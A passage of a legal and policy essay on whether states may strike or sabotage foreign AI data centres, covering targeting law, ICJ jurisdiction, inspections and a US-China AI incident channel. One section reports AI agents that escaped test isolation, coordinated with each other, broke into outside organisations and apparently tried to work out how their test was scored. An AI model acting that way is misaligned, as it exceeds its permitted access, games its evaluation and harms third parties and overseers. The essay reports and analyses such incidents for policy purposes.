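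Proportionality would be even more difficult to show. The judges in Oil Platforms compared the American response with the damage the United States had already suffered. By that measure, any bombing by a state that had suffered no damage would be excessive. The state would need the judges to compare the strike with the harm it expected instead, and they could not do that without deciding what the AI system would have been able to do.

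### Proving that a data centre is a military target

Iran's strikes on data centres in March 2026 show how hard it would be to prove the remaining requirement, that the target was military. On 1 March, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was also damaged, possibly by a drone that hit something nearby. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, calls the strikes the first documented deliberate attack on such commercial data centres in a military operation.

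These strikes took place in a war that was already under way, so they do not show when a state may start one. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* expressly leaves aside whether Iran was entitled to use force against the two Gulf states. It considers only the law of armed conflict, which binds both sides once fighting has begun. The claimant state in the hypothetical would have to satisfy both that law and the law on when a state may use force.

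Under the law of armed conflict, a building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. Iran said the centres supported its enemies' military and intelligence activities. There was some reason to suspect this. Amazon is one of four companies that share an American military cloud contract, and armed forces want computing power close to where they fight, because delays in sending data make AI less useful. But American rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on its military's premises. None of this evidence shows what was running in the centres.

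UNIDIR and Just Security found no public information showing that any armed forces were using the AWS data centres. In *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, Moffet and Travers also found none and consider the strikes likely war crimes. They reach no firm conclusion about the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March because they lack the facts. The Modern War Institute reports that a month later another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai, and that Iran declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. Iran's list identified the owners, but an attacker has to know what each building is used for.

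Iranian state television added that the purpose of the attack was to "identify the role" of the centres. According to a Just Security article, an attacker has to establish a building's role before it fires. In case of doubt, it must treat the building as civilian. This resembles the burden of proof in a self-defence case, because uncertainty counts against the side that uses force. But the American military's manual tells commanders to decide based on the information available at the time, whereas in Oil Platforms the judges also considered documents found during the raid and statements made ten years later.

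A secret training run would be harder to classify than a military cloud service. A building used to train a targeting system for an army may be a lawful target during the training, or if the army has definite plans to use it. But the military contribution must be "actual and discernible", a phrase from a manual on air warfare quoted in Just Security. If the chips were training a general-purpose model that might later design weapons, write advertisements or both, the claimant state would again have to prove the host government's plans. The Court was unconvinced even about Reshadat, where Iran admitted stationing military personnel.

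Proof of some military use could expose civilians to great harm. A legal expert told The Intercept (2026) that, on the dominant view, an entire building can become a military objective once it contributes to military action. The United States and Israel do not separately count damage to the civilian parts of such a building when they judge whether an attack is excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks an attacker must count it. After the strikes in the Gulf, people in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery services, so Scher and colleagues may be too optimistic in expecting that a data centre can probably be shut down without much collateral damage.

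### Covert sabotage below the level of force

A government that lacked the evidence to justify a strike might choose cyber sabotage instead. It could corrupt a model's training data (data poisoning) or quietly introduce errors into the training run. If the sabotage did not amount to a use of force, the government would not need to plead self-defence, so it would not have to prove an armed attack.

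Corn and Jensen, writing for the Lieber Institute, think that data poisoning, like most other cyber sabotage, would probably not be a use of force. The exceptions are likely to involve physical damage. They mention Stuxnet, the malicious software that destroyed Iranian uranium centrifuges around 2010. Many lawyers regard it as a use of force, although no state has officially said so. An operation that switched off a data centre's cooling until its chips burned could also be a use of force.

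Sabotage that is not a use of force can still be unlawful intervention, which is coercion in matters that a state may decide for itself. In the Nicaragua case, the Court found that funding the contras broke the rule against intervention even though it was not a use of force. Corn and Jensen argue that the saboteur's intended result matters more than the damage to the data. If the aim is to dictate the other state's choices, the operation may be coercive.

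They conclude that a carefully designed operation could avoid breaking any rule. That conclusion is less secure for a project like the one in the hypothetical. A government that sabotages a rival's training run to force it to give up superintelligence is trying to control a major national decision, which looks much more like coercion than slowing a competitor does.

An AI agreement would affect the legality of sabotage more than that of bombing. Corn and Jensen think that without one, AI research is in most cases lawful, so other states have no breach to answer with countermeasures. If a state promised not to carry out large training runs and then secretly did so, another party to the agreement could treat sabotage as a countermeasure, but would bear the risk of being mistaken. Countermeasures should also, as far as possible, allow both states to resume complying with their obligations, so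 an operation that permanently destroyed a company's research would be difficult to defend.

If the sabotage were secret and the saboteur denied involvement, the host state would have to prove who had corrupted its data. It might not know that anyone had, because a failed training run can have many causes and bad data may look like an engineer's mistake. The United States faced the same problem of attribution when it could not prove who fired the missile. If the saboteur admitted the operation and called it a countermeasure, it would have to prove the breach that justified it.

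### Intrusions that no government ordered

AI systems have also broken into computers without instructions from any government or even their developers. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed in July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, Anadolu Agency reported.

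None of these incidents was an armed attack by one state on another. But suppose that agents run by a company in one country disabled hospital computers in another, and patients died. The deaths might make the incident grave enough to count as an armed attack, but the victim state would also have to show that the company's government was responsible. The company is not part of the state, and nobody instructed the agents to do what they did. Under the approach in Armed Activities, a government that only failed to prevent the attack would not count as the attacker, although it might have broken other duties.

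Judges Kooijmans and Simma would let a state defend itself against a large attack by irregular forces even if no government was behind it. Extending that view to AI agents would be a further step, because the judges were discussing groups of armed people with hostile aims, whereas METR described agents trying to work out a scoring system. It would also be hard to show that force was necessary if the developer could stop its own agents. OpenAI moved to contain its agents after it identified them as the probable attackers. A victim state would normally have to ask the company or its government to contain the agents before considering bombing a data centre.

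A government that knew its companies' AI agents had repeatedly broken out and did nothing would be in a weaker position. Under the Corfu Channel judgment, a state that knows of a danger on its territory must warn those the danger threatens. After public incidents like those of 2026, a government could no longer plausibly claim to be unaware of the risk.

The evidence could be unusually good because computers may record every message the agents exchange, whereas in Oil Platforms the judges had no launch log and no fragment of the missile. But the company that ran the agents would hold most of those records, and its government might refuse to release them. The same government might have ordered the attack and blamed it on agents acting alone. The victim state would then have to prove that the government had given the order, using records the government controlled.

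## Who would examine the evidence, and what an AI agreement could settle in advance

The hypothetical strike on a data centre reached the International Court of Justice only because both states had accepted its jurisdiction in advance. Most of the states that build the largest AI systems have not done so. A government that bombed a rival's AI project would probably have to defend its evidence to other governments and to its own public, who do not follow the Court's rules on proof. An AI agreement could change that if its members decided before any dispute who would examine the evidence and how.

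### How the three cases reached the Court

The three cases reached the Court by two routes, general declarations and treaties.

The Congo sued Uganda under general declarations that Uganda had made in 1963 and the Congo, then called Zaire, in 1989. Neither declaration excluded any kind of dispute. The Congo also sued Rwanda over the same war, but Rwanda had never made a declaration, and in 2006 the judges held that they had no jurisdiction. They therefore never ruled on Rwanda's conduct, although the Congo's own ambassador had blamed Rwanda for the airborne attack on Kitona.

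Nicaragua relied on both routes. Three days before it sued, George Shultz notified the United Nations that, effective immediately, the American declaration no longer covered disputes with Central American states. The judges held the United States to the six months' notice it had promised when it made the declaration in 1946.

Iran could bring its case only under the 1955 treaty. Article XXI allowed either country to take disputes about the treaty to the International Court of Justice if diplomacy had not settled them, and the Court emphasised that its jurisdiction went no further.

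The United States has since closed both routes. It ended its general acceptance during the Nicaragua case. On 3 October 2018, the day the Court ordered it to lift some sanctions on Iran, it announced that it was leaving the 1955 treaty. It also left a protocol that lets states sue over breaches of the treaty on diplomatic relations, which it had used to sue Iran over the hostages in Tehran. John Bolton, then national security adviser, announced a review of all agreements that "may still expose" the United States, according to Armenpress' *US pulls out of 1955 Iran treaty*.

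Other treaties give the Court less power to rule on the use of force than they seem to. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO countries over their bombing campaign, partly under the Genocide Convention. The United States had joined that convention on condition that nobody could sue it under the convention without its specific consent, and the judges removed the case against it from their list within five weeks. Ukraine sued Russia under the same convention after the 2022 invasion, arguing that Russia had falsely accused it of genocide to justify using force. In February 2024 the judges agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, but held that the convention gave them no power to rule on the invasion.

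### Which leading AI states accept the Court today

According to the United Nations' *Declarations Recognizing as Compulsory the Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, 74 states had general declarations in force in July 2024. The table covers twelve states that might be involved in a dispute over AI. It draws on that list and on the Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Statute of the International Court of Justice*, as it stood in August 2026.

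| State | General declaration | Exclusions that could matter after a strike |
|---|---|---|
| United States, France, Israel | Ended | Not applicable |
| China, Russia, South Korea, United Arab Emirates | None | Not applicable |
| India | 2019 | Armed conflict, self-defence and national security |
| Germany | 2008 | Deployment of its forces abroad and military use of its territory |
| United Kingdom | 2017 | Commonwealth countries; nuclear weapons, unless the other recognised nuclear powers take part |
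| Canada | 2023 | Commonwealth countries |
| Japan | 2015 | None concerning force |

Exclusions work in both directions, because a state accepts the Court's jurisdiction only towards states that have accepted the same obligation. India's exclusion would prevent Japan from suing if India bombed a Japanese data centre, and Japan could rely on the same exclusion to stop India from suing if Japan bombed an Indian one. Of the twelve states, only Japan and either the United Kingdom or Canada could take each other to the Court over a strike without an obvious obstacle, and neither pair is likely to go to war.

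Most leading models also come from states that do not accept the Court's compulsory jurisdiction. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* cites a Stanford count of 59 notable models from American developers last year and one from a British developer.

Even the remaining declarations offer limited protection. All five countries that have one have reserved the right to change its terms immediately by notifying the United Nations, whereas the United States had to give six months' notice in 1984. A government could therefore exclude disputes over AI the day before it attacked. Canada did something similar in May 1994, when it excluded disputes about its enforcement of fishing rules in part of the Atlantic. In March 1995 it seized a Spanish trawler there. Spain sued, and the Court held in 1998 that it had no jurisdiction.

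### Councils, assemblies and inquiries

The Security Council can investigate any dispute that might endanger peace. But its members are governments, and they can vote without weighing the evidence or explaining what persuaded them. The United States and China can each veto a resolution against their own strikes, but since 2022 a standing rule has required the General Assembly to meet within ten working days of any veto to debate the matter.

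No state has a veto in the General Assembly, but the Assembly's resolutions on force are not binding. In November 1986 it voted 94 to 3, with 47 abstentions, to call on the United States to comply with the Nicaragua judgment, but the United States did not.

The Assembly can also ask the Court for an advisory opinion, even if the state concerned objects. This is the easiest way to put a strike by a major AI power before the judges, but it is a poor way to establish facts. When the Court gave its 2004 opinion on the wall in Palestinian territory, Israel argued that the Court should not answer, and it did not present its evidence on the security threat. Buergenthal, the only judge to vote against the main findings, thought his colleagues lacked the facts they needed. In an advisory case, no state loses for failing to prove that it was attacked.

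Allies may see intelligence that the Council never sees, though they have reasons not to challenge it. National inquiries can go further, because they can read secret files and question the people who wrote them. The British inquiry into the Iraq war, led by John Chilcot, concluded in 2016 that the government had presented its judgements about Iraq's weapons "with a certainty that was not justified". A Dutch inquiry had found in 2010 that the invasion had no adequate basis in international law.

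Such inquiries are good at explaining how officials misread intelligence, but they are slow. The Chilcot inquiry reported thirteen years after the invasion of Iraq. The government that used force also usually decides whether to hold an inquiry and what it may publish, and the state it attacked takes no part. An inquiry's records can still be used as evidence in court. In the case against Uganda, the judges used testimony that Ugandan officials had given to the Porter Commission.

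### The first letter to the Security Council

A government that strikes a data centre would have to write to the Security Council long before any inquiry began. Nobody there will test its claims, but the government would be unwise to treat the letter as a formality. In Oil Platforms, the judges compared the American letters with the case that American lawyers presented years later.

In its letter of 19 October 1987 the United States described the missile as the latest in a series of armed attacks, but in court it relied more specifically on the missile. It also alleged in the letter that American helicopters had been shot at, but there was no persuasive evidence for this. When the judges considered whether the platform was a military target, they started from the reasons the United States had given in the letter for choosing it.

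The letter of April 1988 was vaguer. The United States wrote only that it had attacked "military targets" used against neutral shipping, and it later had no evidence of military activity at Salman or Nasr. It also called its action proportionate to the "threat", whereas the judges compared the action with the damage from one mine.

The evidence would have been just as weak without the letters, so they were not why the government lost. But they recorded what it was claiming at the time, which could make a later, better argument look like an afterthought. A careful government would separate what it had observed from what it inferred, explain what the target contributed to the attack, and send a second letter as it learned more.

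If a government admits on the first day that it is only fairly confident, other states may condemn the strike at once, and its opponent will quote the admission. But an exaggerated claim would do the government more harm if the case reached a court. A government that wrote that it had bombed a data centre to prevent a future danger would be stating the kind of aim the judges rejected in Uganda's High Command document.

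### A court clause and a stated standard of proof

The members of an AI agreement could promise in advance to send their disputes to the International Court of Justice or to an arbitration panel. The existing treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in 2024, does not include such a promise. It excludes matters of national defence and requires members to settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice.

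The 1955 treaty is a better model, but because it dealt with commerce, the judges disagreed about whether they should rule on self-defence. An AI agreement could avoid this disagreement by expressly covering any action a member takes against a suspected breach, including force.

If members of an AI agreement had to give a year's notice before leaving, a state that suffered a strike would still have time to sue. Iran filed another case under the 1955 treaty in July 2018, before the United States announced its withdrawal, and in 2021 the Court held that it could hear the case.

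The two most important members, the United States and China, would probably refuse a clause that sends disputes to the Court. Both have opted out of such a clause in the Genocide Convention. If they rejected this one too, it would not protect other members from them, and insisting on it might stop them from joining at all. They might more easily accept a panel that only establishes facts and leaves the legal consequences to the members.

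The members could also state how strong the proof must be, which the Court has avoided doing. The commission that judged claims from the war between Eritrea and Ethiopia openly required clear and convincing evidence, which shows that this is possible. An AI agreement could set different standards for different steps, as in this table, which uses the minimum probabilities assumed earlier.

| Step | Possible standard | Assumed minimum |
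|---|---|---|
| Demanding an inspection | Prima facie evidence | 25% |
| Suspending chip sales or other benefits | Balance of probabilities | Just over 50% |
| A formal finding of a deliberate secret run | Clear and convincing evidence | 80% |

The table leaves out military force because members could not lower the Charter's requirements by agreeing on a weaker standard. For the other steps, members could agree on a number or phrase as the standard, but a panel would still have to decide how to weigh evidence such as an intercepted message. Members could then disagree about whether that evidence met the standard.

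### Inspections, and what a refusal proves

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, has the strictest inspection rules on paper. Any member can request a challenge inspection of any site in another member's territory, and that member has no right to refuse. The convention's 41-member Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours of the request. The inspected state may get as little as twelve hours' notice before the inspectors arrive in the country, and must let them into the site within 108 hours of their arrival. It can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or limiting which rooms they enter, which the convention calls managed access.

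No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years. A request reveals what the accuser suspects and perhaps how it knows, and the accuser is embarrassed if inspectors find nothing. The timetable is also slow for AI. Inspectors give 12 hours' notice and may then wait up to 108 hours for access. Those five days are enough to delete records of a training run or move a copy of the model elsewhere.

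In nuclear inspections, a refusal can have consequences even if it does not prove cheating. Under the standard safeguards agreement, the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency can report a state to the Security Council if inspectors cannot verify that it has kept its nuclear material in peaceful use. In 1993 North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites they suspected because of satellite images. The board found North Korea in breach and reported it. The Council's members did not agree on stronger measures, so the Council only called on the country to cooperate.

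An AI agreement could treat a state's refusal of an inspection as evidence against it. The weight of that evidence should depend on how much more often guilty states would refuse than innocent ones. Suppose satellite images and chip shipments make it 40% likely that a country is conducting a secret training run, or odds of 2 to 3. If inspectors demanded unrestricted access to its data centres, 90% of guilty states might refuse, but so might 60% of innocent ones, to protect their companies' secrets. A refusal would then be only one and a half times as likely from a guilty state as from an innocent one, and would raise the odds to 3 to 3, or 50%.

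Now suppose managed access protects those secrets well enough that only 10% of innocent states refuse, compared with 80% of guilty ones. A refusal is then eight times as likely from a guilty state. The odds of guilt rise to 16 to 3, or about 84%, which would meet even the clear and convincing standard. The figures are invented, but they suggest that negotiators should spend more time on protecting secrets during inspections than on penalties for refusing them.

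A guilty state may admit the inspectors and use managed access to hide what it is doing. Stronger protections for innocent companies give a dishonest government more places to hide a training run.

### Checking secret intelligence

The International Atomic Energy Agency can use intelligence that governments give it, though it has no spies of its own. In 2005 it received more than a thousand pages of documents about alleged Iranian work on nuclear weapons. It compared them with material from more than ten countries and with its own inspections and interviews, and in 2011 it judged the information credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and that there were no credible signs of such work after 2009.

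The International Atomic Energy Agency was most convincing when it could test a tip itself. In 2018 Israel publicly identified a warehouse near Tehran as a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in early 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran could not credibly explain. Governments that distrusted Israeli intelligence could rely on the inspectors' laboratory results instead. Checking can also expose false evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents suggesting that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger, and within weeks the agency reported that they were forgeries.

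Iran's complaint was fair. The agency could show it some of the documents but not give it copies, and the agency's director publicly asked the governments that had supplied them to let the agency share copies. A state can hardly prove that a document is forged without examining it. The agency also depended heavily on Iran's opponents for leads, which made it easier for Iran to call the inquiry biased.

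The AI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues includes a technical body that would collect members' intelligence and carry out challenge inspections. This body could at least check whether several governments were relying on the same source, which outsiders cannot do. But it would have more trouble verifying a tip than nuclear inspectors do. Uranium leaves particles that are hard to remove, whereas the records of a training run are files that the suspect controls. Unless the agreement required tamper-resistant records on the chips themselves, inspectors might find the computers but no evidence of what they had been used for.

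A technical body's findings could still carry weight in court. In the Bosnian genocide case, the judges said they should in principle accept as "highly persuasive" the findings of fact that the war crimes tribunal made at trial. They might treat the body's findings the same way if both sides had been able to challenge its evidence.

Other courts have tried to hear secrets directly:

- At the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, a state could ask a judge to examine sensitive documents in a closed hearing without the other side.
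- In the World Trade Organization's disputes over Airbus and Boeing, approved people could read the most sensitive commercial data only under strict security.
- In some British cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the secret evidence on behalf of a party who may not see it.

The special advocate is the most promising model for an AI panel, because somebody at least argues against the secret evidence. But the advocate normally cannot discuss that evidence with the client, who may be the only person able to explain it. The European Court of Human Rights held in 2009 that a detainee must know enough about the allegations to answer them. A state accused of a secret training run would likewise need to know the alleged building and dates, but an intelligence service may refuse to release even that.

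### Consultation and the United States-China channel

An agreement could also require a state to raise its suspicion with the other side before it acts. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a member ten days to answer a request for clarification. The United States and the Soviet Union used a more private forum, a joint commission set up under their arms treaties of 1972. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty on missile defences did not allow it. The Soviet government said for years that the radar was for tracking objects in space. It let American visitors see the site in 1987, admitted the breach in 1989 and later dismantled the radar.

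Consultation helped to establish the truth without force, and it would have given judges the record of complaint that they looked for and did not find in *Oil Platforms*. The objection is that consultation takes time. Six years was tolerable for an unfinished radar, but a training run may last only weeks, and a warning lets the suspect hide the evidence. An agreement could shorten the deadline for a reply to a day or two and require the suspect to leave the site untouched until it has replied.

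The closest thing to such a procedure between the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, is the incident channel they announced after the Washington summit of September 2026. The White House said they "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" (quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). SI stands for superintelligence, President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Chinese statement was almost identical but used "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

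By November the channel was still being set up. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries "are establishing" it, as Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported. According to the text of his speech, cited by the Azerbaijani news agency Report in *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026), each country would use the channel to tell the other about serious incidents involving its own models. That could stop one side from mistaking runaway AI agents for a deliberate attack. The channel is much less useful to a government that suspects the other of hiding a project, because the other would have to report itself.

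In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, investment manager Stephen Wu asked what counts as an incident and "who sits at each end". The two governments do not seem to have answered either question at the Shenzhen summit of 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to the newspaper's *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

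A more basic problem, according to Lee and Hedlin, is that American officials might have nothing to pass on, because no federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. The main federal office that tests AI models has a budget of 15 million dollars a year, compared with almost 90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no equivalent specialised body.

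A wider agreement looks distant. At Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to work together on AI safety and keep AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain the technology (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The channel does not depend on such a treaty, and the two governments could widen it at any time to cover questions about each other's projects.
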